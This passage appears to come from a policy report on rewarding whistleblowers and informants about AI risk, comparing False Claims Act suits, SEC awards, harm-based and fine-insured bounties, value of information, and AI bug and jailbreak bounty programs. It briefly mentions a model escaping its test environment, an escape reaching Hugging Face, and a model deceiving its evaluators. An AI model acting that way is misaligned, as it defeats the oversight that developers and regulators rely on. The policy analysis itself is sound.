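Insiders and other private citizens filed 12,643 suits between 1987 and 2018, or 71 percent of all cases under the act, and received more than $7 billion in rewards. Employees who expose fraud can also put their jobs at risk. In an earlier study that Dey and colleagues cite, by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), 82 percent of the 17 employees who had exposed corporate fraud were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

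The Tenet case suggests that a large potential reward may not be enough to bring an insider forward. According to the SEC's complaint, managers and employees were asking the company's top lawyer whether the price increases were legal as early as 1999. Tenet later paid $788 million over the outlier claims, and a 15 percent reward would have been $118 million. But the first suit over the scheme came three years after those questions, when an outsider had already published the story. The employees may not have realized that the scheme was illegal, or how much a suit could be worth. AI employees could have the same difficulty with a safety law that is only a year or two old.

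### The suits that go nowhere

Critics of the act can point to the high share of suits that fail, most of which the government declined to join. Dey and colleagues themselves wrote in an earlier version of their paper that the low share of settled cases raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations.

| | Government joined | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all suits, 1986–2012 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
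| Suits that recovered money | 92% | About 9% |
| Relator's share of the recovery | 15–25% | 25–30% |
| Reward needed by an employee with $2 million to lose | About $2.5 million | About $24 million |

The first two rows come from Leder-Luis's data, with the 9 percent calculated from his figures. The last row applies the formula for the reporting threshold, using a wait of two and a half years in both cases.

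The extra percentage points for pursuing a case without the government fall far short of making up for the worse odds. If $10 million is at stake, a relator can expect an average of at least $1.4 million when the government joins and less than $300,000 when it doesn't. This is partly because the department tends to pick the stronger cases. The difference also means that officials' decision to join or decline affects a relator's expected reward far more than the percentages Congress wrote into the law do.

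A failed suit may still have had merit. Leder-Luis notes that relators drop some good cases because of the expense, and that nervous companies settle some bad ones. But whether or not a suit has merit, the company has to defend itself and the government has to examine the complaint.

Occasionally a declined suit wins a huge award. The relators in the Janssen case went to trial without the government and won the largest judgment in the act's history. It consisted of $1.28 billion in penalties and $360 million in triple damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The penalties were so large because the jury found Janssen responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims, and the penalty averaged about $8,000 per claim.

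This case gives business groups their best argument. They told the appeals court that the fine was unconstitutionally excessive, in a brief described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products, L.P* (2025). The relators' reward grows with the fine, and their share of the full judgment would be $410 million to $492 million. That is more than three times the government's loss, which was $120 million before tripling. Such a large reward is hard to justify unless the case was so risky that nobody would have brought it for less.

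Very few relators are overpaid in this way. Half of successful relators in Leder-Luis's data received less than $229,000, which many employees would consider poor compensation for a lost career. A cap on the largest awards would therefore leave most relators' rewards unchanged. It might still reduce the number of suits, because many relators' lawyers work for a share of the winnings and may rely on an occasional very large award.

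### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

Companies can try to end these suits altogether by arguing that they violate the Constitution, which gives the president the job of enforcing federal law. In 2024, a federal judge in Florida agreed, ruling in the Zafirov case that a relator acts as an officer of the United States and so needs a formal appointment.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, unanimously threw out that decision on September 1, 2026. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that relators are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position. Four other appeals courts had already rejected similar challenges. But the Eleventh Circuit sent two questions back to the Florida judge, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA*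 (2026): whether the suits take away executive power that belongs to the president, and whether they interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out.

Other challenges were still before the Third and Fifth Circuits in September, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. The Third Circuit case is the Janssen appeal. The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide, and three justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have voiced concerns about these suits, according to National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026).

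The dispute is about private people suing on the government's behalf, not about paying them for information. A program like the SEC's, in which the agency decides whether to bring a case and then rewards the informant, should be much safer. Congress would take an unnecessary risk by relying on qui tam suits alone to reward AI whistleblowers. But if it avoided them and used only an SEC-style program, informants couldn't go to court when the agency ignored their evidence.

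### What an AI employee could use the act for

The act applies only when someone knowingly makes a false claim for federal money or avoids paying money owed to the government. Besides billing fraud, the Justice Department uses the act against contractors that knowingly violate the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. An AI developer that won a federal contract with false statements about its safety tests could face a similar case.

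Suppose a federal agency pays $20 million for a model after the developer falsely assures the agency that the model cannot escape its test environment. An employee who knows the truth sues. The reward then depends on how much of the $20 million a court considers lost.

| The government's loss | Triple damages | Relator's reward if the government joins | Relator's reward if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|
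| $20 million, because the model was unusable | $60 million | $9 million–$15 million | $15 million–$18 million |
| $2 million, because most of the work was sound | $6 million | $900,000–$1.5 million | $1.5 million–$1.8 million |
| Nothing, because no agency bought the model | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An employee who has $2 million to lose and doesn't know whether the government will join the case would need a reward of about $7 million. The reward in the first row is large enough, but the one in the second is not. Penalties for each false claim would add little if the developer had sent only a few invoices. Janssen's penalties were so high because the case involved nearly 160,000 false claims.

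The amounts in the first row are far above $300,000, the most that a 30 percent share of a California or New York fine for a first violation would provide. An employee whose company sells to the government could therefore receive much more under the False Claims Act than from a reward attached to the new AI safety laws. But the reward would depend on the price of the contract, not on the danger. If a company sold the same model to one agency for $20 million and to another for $200,000, the second sale would support a reward a hundredth as large.

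Most safety lapses, including the escape that reached Hugging Face, would not qualify for a reward under the Act unless the company had also deceived a federal customer. A dangerous capability that the developer hid from the public but never misrepresented to the government would not qualify either.

The seal is also a problem when the danger is immediate. It gives the Justice Department time to investigate without alerting the company, which makes sense for a billing fraud that has already gone on for years. But if a model might escape next week, the company needs to know right away, so an employee would have to warn someone who could stop the test and treat the lawsuit as a separate matter.

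## Should the reward follow the harm averted?

If an employee's warning leads the company to repair its test environment in time, a harm-based reward would pay the employee, while a reward set as a share of the penalty would pay nothing. The SEC has refused an award to an informant who helped it stop a fraud before the fraud had taken in any money.

### The investor who reported too early

In April 2010 the SEC (2010) accused Timothy McGinn and David Smith, who ran an investment firm in Albany, New York, of misusing investors' money. They had raised about $120 million through more than 25 unregistered debt offerings. A court froze their assets, and in July it barred them from selling more securities without its approval.

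McGinn and Smith started another venture that summer anyway. On paper, it belonged to their former administrative assistant, who said her only job was typing documents, according to Security Systems News' *McGinn, already charged with fraud, now in contempt of court*. They wanted to raise $543,000 and lend $425,000 of it to a small alarm company in Georgia at 19.62 percent interest, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Alarm Industry Investors McGinn and Smith Launch New Venture*.

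Paul Zindell, a retired newspaper owner who had invested with the firm, told the SEC about the plan, and the agency asked the court to intervene. A judge found McGinn in contempt on December 1, according to the docket on the website of the McGinn Smith Receiver, who managed what was left of the firm. The judge barred him from going ahead with the offering, froze the new company's assets and ordered him to return any payments from its accounts. Smith had already resigned from the venture and avoided a contempt finding.

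The SEC later won its main case against the two men, and Zindell applied for a share of the money, but the agency refused. The SEC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2023) appears to be that refusal, since the facts and timing match, although the names are blacked out. The claimant argued that his help had prevented losses to investors and preserved assets for the victims of the original fraud. The SEC accepted that its staff had not known about the new scheme until he told them, and that his evidence had helped persuade the court. But the evidence had not affected the outcome of the main case, which concerned other misconduct, and the new scheme had raised no money to recover.

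Zindell appealed as John Doe, and in *John Doe v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the refusal in a memorandum of less than three pages. The law leaves awards to the SEC's discretion, so the judges asked only whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence, which is evidence a reasonable person might find adequate. Informants qualify for an award only if their information "led to" successful enforcement. The judges held that the success of the main case was not based even partly on Doe's information, and that the information had not contributed significantly to it. Doe also argued that the SEC had too little evidence, but the judges knew of no rule requiring the agency to corroborate a declaration from its own lead attorney. They did not discuss the losses he had prevented, and their ruling generally sets no precedent.

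In *Can Whistleblowers Report Too Early?*, Rusting and Wanamaker (2025), who work at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, identify Doe as Zindell and quote an exchange from the hearing. Judge de Alba asked whether Doe would have had a better argument if the SEC had collected money, and the agency's lawyer, Stephen Yoder, said yes. She then suggested that Doe would have done better to wait "until the fraudsters got away with it a little bit more," and Yoder agreed. He said that Doe "absolutely did the right thing," but that the law doesn't reward everyone whose information the SEC uses, which was "simply a balance that Congress struck."

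That defense is fair as far as the statute goes, but Zindell blames the SEC's rules and thinks the agency could easily change them. The court didn't settle this, because, according to Yoder, Doe had not argued that the rules conflicted with the statute.

Waiting might not have helped Zindell much either. Even if McGinn had raised the full $543,000, that would have fallen short of the $1 million in sanctions required for an award, unless the SEC added a large fine or counted the scheme as part of the main case. If it had counted the two together, the reward could easily have been too large. The minimum share is 10 percent, so once the SEC had collected $5.4 million in the main case, Zindell would have received about as much as McGinn had hoped to raise from the new scheme.

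A whistleblower who stops a fraud early can earn a large reward when there is money to recover. Elkind and Jones (2014) describe a $14.7 million SEC award for a tip that halted a fraudulent hotel project near Chicago's O'Hare airport. By then its promoter had raised $147 million from Chinese investors. The tip may have kept other people from investing, but the program based the award on the $147 million and paid nothing extra for protecting them.

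Helping the SEC recover money doesn't always earn an award, though. *SEC Whistleblower Award Denial Risks Agency's Ability to Recover Investor Funds* (Jonsson, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the agency denied an award to an informant whose evidence had led a court to reinstate a penalty. The court had waived the penalty because the defendant claimed to be too poor to pay. According to the National Law Review, SEC staff reasoned that the evidence concerned "only the collectability of relief."

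### Calculating the harm averted

The harm averted is the fall in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm:

harm averted = (p₀ − p₁) × L

Here p₀ is the chance of the harm without the report, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the harm happens. The reward is some fraction of the result.

If a report about a dangerous model cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the expected harm averted is 0.015 × $10 billion, or $150 million. A reward of 1 percent of that would pay the informant $1.5 million. If the true probabilities were both ten times lower, the reward should have been $150,000.

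| Estimated chance of a $10 billion loss | Expected harm averted | Reward at 1 percent | Share needed to pay $12.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2% to 0.5% | $150 million | $1.5 million | 8% |
| Falls from 0.2% to 0.05% | $15 million | $150,000 | 81% |
| Falls from 5% to 0.5% | $450 million | $4.5 million | 3% |
| Falls from 2% to 1.5%, because the repair is poor | $50 million | $500,000 | 24% |

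The last column uses the reporting threshold of the employee with $2 million to lose and a one-in-five chance of payment. To reach that threshold, a legislature would have to give away a small part of the benefit in the first row and most of it in the second.

The formula also leaves out the cost of the precaution. If repairing the test environment delays a product and costs the developer $50 million, the report in the first row still leaves society $100 million better off. The one in the second row, which could be the same report, leaves society $35 million worse off, and there would be no reason to reward it.

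### Nobody can check the estimate

Once the company has repaired the environment, nobody will find out what would have happened without the repair. If no accident follows, that is equally consistent with a risk before the repair of 2 percent or 0.2 percent.

Evidence from other companies would accumulate slowly. Suppose other developers ran the same kind of test without the repair and nothing went wrong. If the true risk were 2 percent per test, a clean record would still be more likely than not after 30 tests, and it would take about 150 tests for the chance of one to fall to one in twenty. By then the models would have changed, and no responsible regulator would let 150 developers run the test to measure the risk. Leder-Luis could estimate how much lawsuits had saved Medicare only because he had years of bills to compare, and even then it is unclear how much of the largest saving came from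 the lawsuits.

An independent panel could estimate the harm averted. Its individual errors would matter little if they averaged out, since an employee deciding whether to report cares mostly about the average reward. But overestimating by some factor raises the average more than underestimating by the same factor lowers it. If the panel is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high, the average reward is 3.7 times what it should be.

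The people who know most about the hazard also have reasons to misstate it. An informant who puts the original risk at 5 percent instead of 2 percent triples the reward. The company would rather call the risk negligible, because a high figure makes its managers look reckless. A law can punish informants who lie under oath about what a model did, but it can hardly punish them for saying that the risk seemed like 5 percent.

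Officials might respond by marking down every estimate, which would penalize honest informants. Suppose they routinely halve the starting risk that informants report. If an informant truthfully reported 2 percent, the estimated fall in risk shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5, and the reward drops by two-thirds.

### Several people can prevent the same harm

Others could also have exposed McGinn's new scheme. In late October 2010, the Albany *Times Union* published a story about it based on the offering document and information from two people who knew of the venture. An SEC official said on October 27 that the agency already knew of the venture and had alerted the court, according to Security Systems News' *New investment venture for two charged with fraud*. Even if Zindell had said nothing, the story might have scared off investors or prompted the SEC to act, so his report could have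 prevented anywhere from almost none of the loss to all of it.

The loss is uncertain too, although the offering document limited how much McGinn could take. The Georgia company was a real business and might have repaid its loan.

The formula produces strange results when several people report. Suppose three engineers warn a regulator about the same model and together avert an expected $150 million of harm. If any one warning would have been enough, no single engineer made a difference, so each reward is zero. If the regulator needed all three to understand the problem, each engineer can claim the full $150 million, and at 1 percent the rewards add up to $4.5 million instead of $1.5 million.

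If the regulator divided a single reward of $1.5 million among everyone who reported the problem, an engineer would expect less when more colleagues knew about it, and a whole team will often know about a dangerous model. Paying only the first person to report would encourage speed, but it would give nothing to the engineer who reports a day later with the test logs that prove the danger.

### Rare catastrophes take over the sum

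The $10 billion loss in the example is large but ordinary, whereas some people think AI could kill everyone. A harm-based reward needs some way to handle that possibility.

Suppose the law values each life at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use when they weigh safety rules. Eight billion lives are then worth $80,000 trillion. A report that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a billion averts $80 million of expected harm, about half the total in the original example. If it cuts the chance by one in a million, it averts $80 billion, and a 1 percent reward is $800 million. An official could not learn from any test on a model which of these reductions to assume, or whether the report reduced the risk at all.

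The legislature could cap the loss that counts toward the reward at, say, $10 billion. That would keep the rewards affordable, but the cap would then largely determine their size in the cases that matter most.

If officials waited for a near miss, they would have something to observe. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes changing the law so that people can sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. An informant who helped prove such a case could receive a share of the damages. But an employee who prevented even the near miss would be in Zindell's position.

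### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system that would put a price on risky conduct in advance. Courts would punish nearly all crimes with cash fines, and everyone would have to carry insurance that could pay them. Private bounty hunters would investigate crimes, and whoever convinced a court that someone was guilty would collect a bounty. This system became known as a fine-insured bounty.

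In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson says the fine should equal the best estimate of the harm from one more crime of that type, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the cost of enforcement. Suppose a law requires developers to seal off hacking tests from the internet, and officials estimate that an unsealed test adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected harm is $150 million. If enforcers catch half of all violations and each case costs $10 million, the fine is $150 million ÷ 0.5 + $10 million, or $310 million.

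A small developer could not pay that, so its insurer would. If the insurer thinks the developer has a 10 percent chance of breaking the rule in a given year, it expects to pay 0.1 × 0.5 × $310 million, or $15.5 million, and charges at least that much. Better containment that cut the chance to 1 percent would save the developer nearly $14 million a year in premiums. The insurer also has good reason to inspect the test environment.

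The website Extinction Bounties applies the idea to dangerous AI development. Its piece *How large should an extinction bounty be?* starts from Hanson's formula and looks for a lower limit on the harm of risking human extinction.

Setting the bounty in advance helps informants greatly because nobody has to prove what would have happened without the report. To collect it, an employee only has to show that the company ran an unsealed test, even one that did no damage. Exaggerating the risk gains the employee nothing, since officials have already set the fine and the bounty. Both amounts still depend on an estimate as uncertain as before. If the probabilities were ten times lower, the fine should have been $40 million. But officials make that estimate once, in public, before anyone has a reward at stake.

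Reports that come before the violation are still a problem, because if the employee warns the company and it seals the test, there is no crime and no bounty. Hanson admits that a bounty hunter who sees a crime coming might simply wait for it. At first he wanted hunters to sell such warnings to the insurer. An unsealed test would cost the insurer an expected $155 million, so it could pay the employee $5 million and still save an expected $150 million. Because that payment would be certain and immediate, an employee with $2 million to lose would need only $2 million, not $12.2 million. No official would have to work out how much harm the warning had prevented.

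Hanson then largely gave up on the idea, because people could use the same conversations to sell their silence about crimes that had already happened. Where the fine is much larger than the bounty, he would limit contact between hunters and insurers and rely on insurers to watch their own clients. He worries less about amateurs who find evidence by chance, and an AI engineer is more like one of these amateurs than a professional hunter. A law could perhaps let employees sell a warning to an insurer if the insurer had to pass it on to the regulator.

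### Objections to the scheme

A bounty below the fine leaves room for bribery, as in the enforcement models, and Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists bribery among the scheme's main problems. Hanson points out that such deals are risky for the briber, because the hunter may be secretly recording the negotiation and can always come back for more money.

Hanson would lower the fine for offenders who turn themselves in quickly, and nobody would collect a bounty in those cases. That encourages developers to disclose accidents. But a developer that suspects an employee is about to report could confess first, and the employee would get nothing for having forced the confession.

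Insurance is probably the weakest part of the plan for AI. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* predicts that private insurers would appear quickly. But car insurers can set premiums from millions of past accidents, while an insurer of AI developers would have only a handful of incidents and would face the same unknown probabilities as a government panel. Hanson's suggested minimum coverage, "at least a few million dollars," is also far below a $310 million fine. One of his readers asked why people would avoid crimes if their premiums covered the cost. The answer depends on whether insurers can tell careful clients from careless ones, which is currently hard to do with AI developers.

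Some offenders would still be unable to pay. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes ordinary jail as the fallback. Jail might deter an executive, but it would not produce money for the informant, so the bounty would need another source of funding.

Huge fines could also scare researchers away from useful work, including safety research, if the law defined the offense vaguely. Extinction Bounties acknowledges this risk. A precise definition solves that problem but leaves gaps. For example, a rule about sealing off hacking tests would not cover a model that deceived its evaluators, so an employee who reported the deception could not claim a bounty.

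## Should the reward follow the value of the information?

If the reward depended on how much a report improves someone's decision, it could cover the dangers that Hanson's list of offenses leaves out.

### What a report is worth

Economists call this quantity the value of information. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a developer release a new model and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cost society $1 billion. Halting the release would cost $150 million whether or not the model is dangerous, because people would lose a useful product.

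Without more information, allowing the release has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1 billion, or $100 million. That is less than $150 million, so the regulator allows it.

If an informant could reveal for certain whether the model was dangerous, the regulator would halt it only if it was. The expected cost would fall from $100 million to 0.1 × $150 million, or $15 million, so perfect information is worth $85 million.

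Real informants make mistakes. Suppose they would raise the alarm about 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe, so the regulator would hear 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones. An alarm raises the chance of danger to 80 in 170, or 47 percent, and the regulator halts the release. With no alarm, the chance falls to 20 in 830, or 2.4 percent, and the release goes ahead. The expected cost is now

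0.17 × $150 million + 0.02 × $1 billion = $45.5 million

which is $54.5 million less than before. That is what reports of this quality are worth on average.

A report that repeats known facts leaves the regulator's estimate of the chance of danger at 10 percent, so the release still goes ahead and the report is worth nothing. New information is also worthless if it is too weak to raise the estimate above 15 percent, because halting the release makes sense only above that level. If informants raised false alarms about more than half of all safe models, an alarm would not raise the estimate that far, and the regulator would ignore it.

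The value also depends on what the regulator believed at the start:

| Chance of danger before the report | Decision without a report | Value of perfect information | Value of the imperfect reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | $8.5 million | $0 |
| 10% | Release | $85 million | $54.5 million |
| 15% | Either | $127.5 million | $89.3 million |
| 30% | Halt | $105 million | $43.5 million |
| 50% | Halt | $75 million | $0 |

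Information is worth most to an undecided regulator. A regulator who initially sees a 1 percent chance that a model is dangerous would raise that estimate to only 7.5 percent after an alarm, and would still allow the release. If the initial estimate were 30 percent, the regulator would halt the release by default, so the useful informant would be someone with good evidence that the model is safe. Programs that pay a share of a fine cannot reward that person.

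The first informant to change the decision provides most of the value. In the 10 percent case, the regulator halts the release after one alarm. A second informant of the same reliability could not reverse that decision, even by saying the model is safe, because the chance of danger would still be about 16 percent. This partly answers the puzzle of the three engineers who warn about the same model, but it doesn't help when the regulator needs evidence from all three before it will act.

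### The most a regulator should pay

The $54.5 million is an average that includes the cases where nobody raises an alarm. An actual alarm is worth about $321 million, because it lets the regulator accept a cost of $150 million to avoid an expected loss of $471 million.

This is the most that an alarm is worth, but the reward doesn't need to be that large. The employee with $2 million to lose would report for a promised reward of $12.2 million, less than 4 percent of that maximum. The value of the information shows only whether a report is worth that reward.

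The calculation depends on guesses, such as the estimate of harm averted. If a dangerous release would cost $300 million instead of $1 billion, an alarm would no longer justify a halt, so its value would drop from $321 million to zero. The calculation also assumes that the regulator can halt the release, as the one proposed in the December bills could. A warning to an agency that only receives incident reports would have little value unless it reached someone who could act on it, such as the developer or its customers.

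### How bug bounties price information

Software companies have paid for information this way for decades without calculating the value of each report. They publish a price for each level of severity and pay for faults that they can confirm and didn't already know about.

The test of novelty has become stricter. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) says that the company, which makes the Firefox browser, now reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find a security bug. An outside report of a bug the tools would have caught that week gives the company little new information. Mozilla also requires a simple test case that reproduces the problem, since engineers rarely act on a claim they can't confirm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, likewise pays nothing for a security report without enough detail to reproduce the fault.

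Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model to get past its safeguards. The scale compares what a jailbreak gives an attacker with the tools that attackers already have. In the company's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak is serious if no other tool could have found the flaw at that time. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same behavior rates zero today. The scale measures the danger of a jailbreak rather than the value of reporting it, but both depend on what other people already know.

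### What AI companies pay

Bounties for unsafe AI behavior are newer than those for ordinary security flaws, and most of them pay less.

| Program | What it pays for | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Security flaws in its software | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | A jailbreak that defeats a whole set of biosafety questions | $50,000 |
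| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Harmful actions by AI agents and other abuse risks | $7,500 |
| Anthropic private bounty, mid-2026 | New jailbreaks that work across a wide range of harmful biology questions | $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | Hijacked AI systems, data leaks and similar faults | $20,000 |
| OpenAI open-model contest, August 2025 | New flaws in one freely available model | $50,000 to each of ten teams |

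OpenAI has quickly raised its rewards for reporting security flaws. After it increased the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). Clear reports earn a multiple of the base amount because a reliable demonstration helps engineers write a fix.

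The rules are stricter for safety findings. OpenAI's safety bounty (2026) covers cases where an attacker's text hijacks someone's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. Other harmful actions by an agent must involve "plausible and material harm." The program excludes jailbreaks and answers that anyone could easily find with a search engine. The maximum reward of $7,500, reported by SecurityWeek, is for serious, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear steps for fixing them, and OpenAI can choose to pay less.

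OpenAI's bounty program appears to have paid very little. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from about mid-2026, counted six rewards in total. The average reward over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may know about the program, or the company may be defining valid findings narrowly to save money.

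OpenAI pays for biology jailbreaks separately. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get past the safeguards on all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the main reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

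Anthropic's rewards have also grown. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across high-risk subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, and in 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for an unreleased safety system. According to the forum post, the current program offers $35,000 and also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. That event may therefore account for most of the total. Like OpenAI's public program, Google's does not reward people for getting a model to produce forbidden content.

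The open-model contest worked differently because OpenAI was paying for the best findings, however many people entered. Weedon (2025) explains in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that the contest rewarded "novel" vulnerabilities, which no one had identified before, in gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on most laptops. Experts from OpenAI and other labs chose ten teams to share $500,000 equally, according to Turkmenportal. Holistic AI, one of the winners, reports that more than 600 teams took part, so the average prize per participating team was under $850.

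Anyone who had downloaded gpt-oss-20b could keep using the original version, so OpenAI could not fix a flaw in every copy. The findings were mainly useful for future decisions, such as how to train the next model or whether to add safeguards around this one.

Outside companies run contests too. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI developers.

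### Do higher prices bring better reports?

The best evidence comes from Google, which in July 2024 raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left its lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*. Most of them work at Google, and they had access to its internal records.

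They measured the response as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.2 (0.1–0.5) |
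| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.2 (0.1–0.6) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.3 (0.4–5.4) |

The response was strongest for flaws in the most sensitive systems, where reports went from about one every three months to more than three a month. The elasticity for these flaws was 7.2, but the interval runs from 2.2 to 32 because so few were reported before the reward increase.

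Higher rewards therefore seem to attract more of the rarest and best reports, but they are an expensive way to increase the total. Google spent about $148,000 more per month on these bugs and received 13 more of them, so each additional bug cost about $11,500. That is almost three times the average reward, because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway.

The reward increase may not have caused all of this change. Wang and colleagues found no clear jump in bugs overall at the moment the rewards rose, although they did find one for the most sensitive systems. Two Google programs that kept their old rewards had no significant change in any type of bug, which makes a general surge in bug hunting a less likely explanation.

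The number of newcomers did not rise, but the higher rewards seem to have attracted a few very productive ones and turned experienced researchers toward harder targets. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bug hunter. Professionals search for a living and respond to larger rewards. Others come across a bug while using a product, and once the payment is enough to make writing a report worthwhile, raising it has little effect on them.

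An AI company employee who learns of a danger at work is more like the second kind of bug hunter. But reporting it could cost the employee $2 million, while reporting a bug in a Google product takes a few hours of work. Google's experience suggests that a reward well above the amount needed to get the employee to report would bring in few extra reports, but it doesn't show how large that amount is.

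Older research also links higher rewards to more reports, but *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) cites a finding that reports to many programs still declined over time. Each new bug is harder to find than the last, so a program may have to keep raising its rewards to receive the same number of reports.

### Competing with other buyers

A company running a bounty often competes with exploit brokers, who buy security flaws to resell to people who want to use them. Wang and colleagues note that brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs, but for a much smaller selection of flaws.

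In the model in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), the best bounty for a severe flaw rises with the damage an attack would do and with what criminals could gain from it. It falls when researchers also build their reputation by reporting. If recognition is worth an extra $1,000 to a researcher, the company can cut the bounty by $500, although public credit and careful handling of reports also cost money.

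Setting every reward high enough to compete with outside offers would be wasteful, since brokers don't want most flaws and many researchers would never sell to one. Competing matters most for the few findings that would be very useful to an attacker, such as a jailbreak that makes a model help with biological weapons. OpenAI's $50,000 reward is modest for that, although requiring participants to apply and show relevant experience presumably keeps out some people who would be tempted to sell.

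The employer may be the competing buyer for an employee's warning. OpenAI in effect offered Kokotajlo roughly $2 million for his silence by tying his equity to a promise not to disparage the company. Recognition is also a poor substitute for money, because an anonymous whistleblower gets no public credit and a named one may lose a career.

### When AI finds faults cheaply

AI tools have made security flaws much easier to find, which can lower the value of reporting one. Suppose a flaw would cost a company $1 million if an attacker found it first. If the company's own tools have a 95 percent chance of finding it first, an outsider's report is worth at most $50,000.

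Google has moved its rewards in this direction. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes changes to two programs in 2026. The base reward for a common type of flaw in the Chrome browser is now $500, and some Chrome rewards are a tenth of what they were. For its Android phones, Google is favoring flaws that AI tools have trouble finding, and it raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. Google expected its total payments to grow despite the cuts.

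Other programs have cut rewards more broadly. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ уничтожил Bug Bounty. Даже Intel перестала платить за найденные уязвимости*, reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely used open-source software, lowered its payment for a critical flaw from $9,250 to $2,257. The chipmaker Intel, which had offered up to $100,000, stopped paying in September 2026 and gave no reason. Its new unpaid channel showed 25 submissions by the end of the month, so some people still report without pay, but it is too early to know whether the best researchers are among them.

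GitHub, which hosts software projects, now pays the public a fixed amount for each severity level, from $250 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and reserves higher rewards for a group of proven researchers (GitHub, 2026). This limits what it spends on low-effort submissions. A flood of such submissions led Google to stop accepting one category of report in October (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

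Many of the extra reports are good, though. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, by HackerOne co-founder Rice, says that the company, which runs bounty programs for other organizations, received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76 percent in a year. About a quarter were valid, the same proportion as before. But organizations fixed only 19 percent more flaws than a year earlier. A company with a long backlog gains little from a report of one more minor flaw, because it won't act on it for months. A proposed repair may then be worth more than the discovery, and Google now strongly encourages people who report Android flaws to include one.

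A report can be just as valuable when the flaw was easy to find. Rice warns that attackers have the same tools for finding flaws and can turn one into an attack within hours, so a company that might have had months to find a serious flaw now needs to hear about it immediately.

The same reasoning applies to unsafe AI behavior. If automated testers can find most ordinary jailbreaks, the rewards for reporting them should fall. But better tools do not let outsiders test a model that the developer has not released or read the developer's internal evaluation results. Information that only insiders have should therefore keep its value, and it may become a larger share of the information worth paying for.

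### Paying for undisclosed capabilities

In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, a company misstates the results of its own cyberattack tests. The company may owe no fine, but the true results could determine whether a regulator allows the release.

A company would have no reason to pay a bug bounty for this information, because it already has the results and making them public would hurt it. The information is valuable only to people outside the company, so one of them would have to pay for it.

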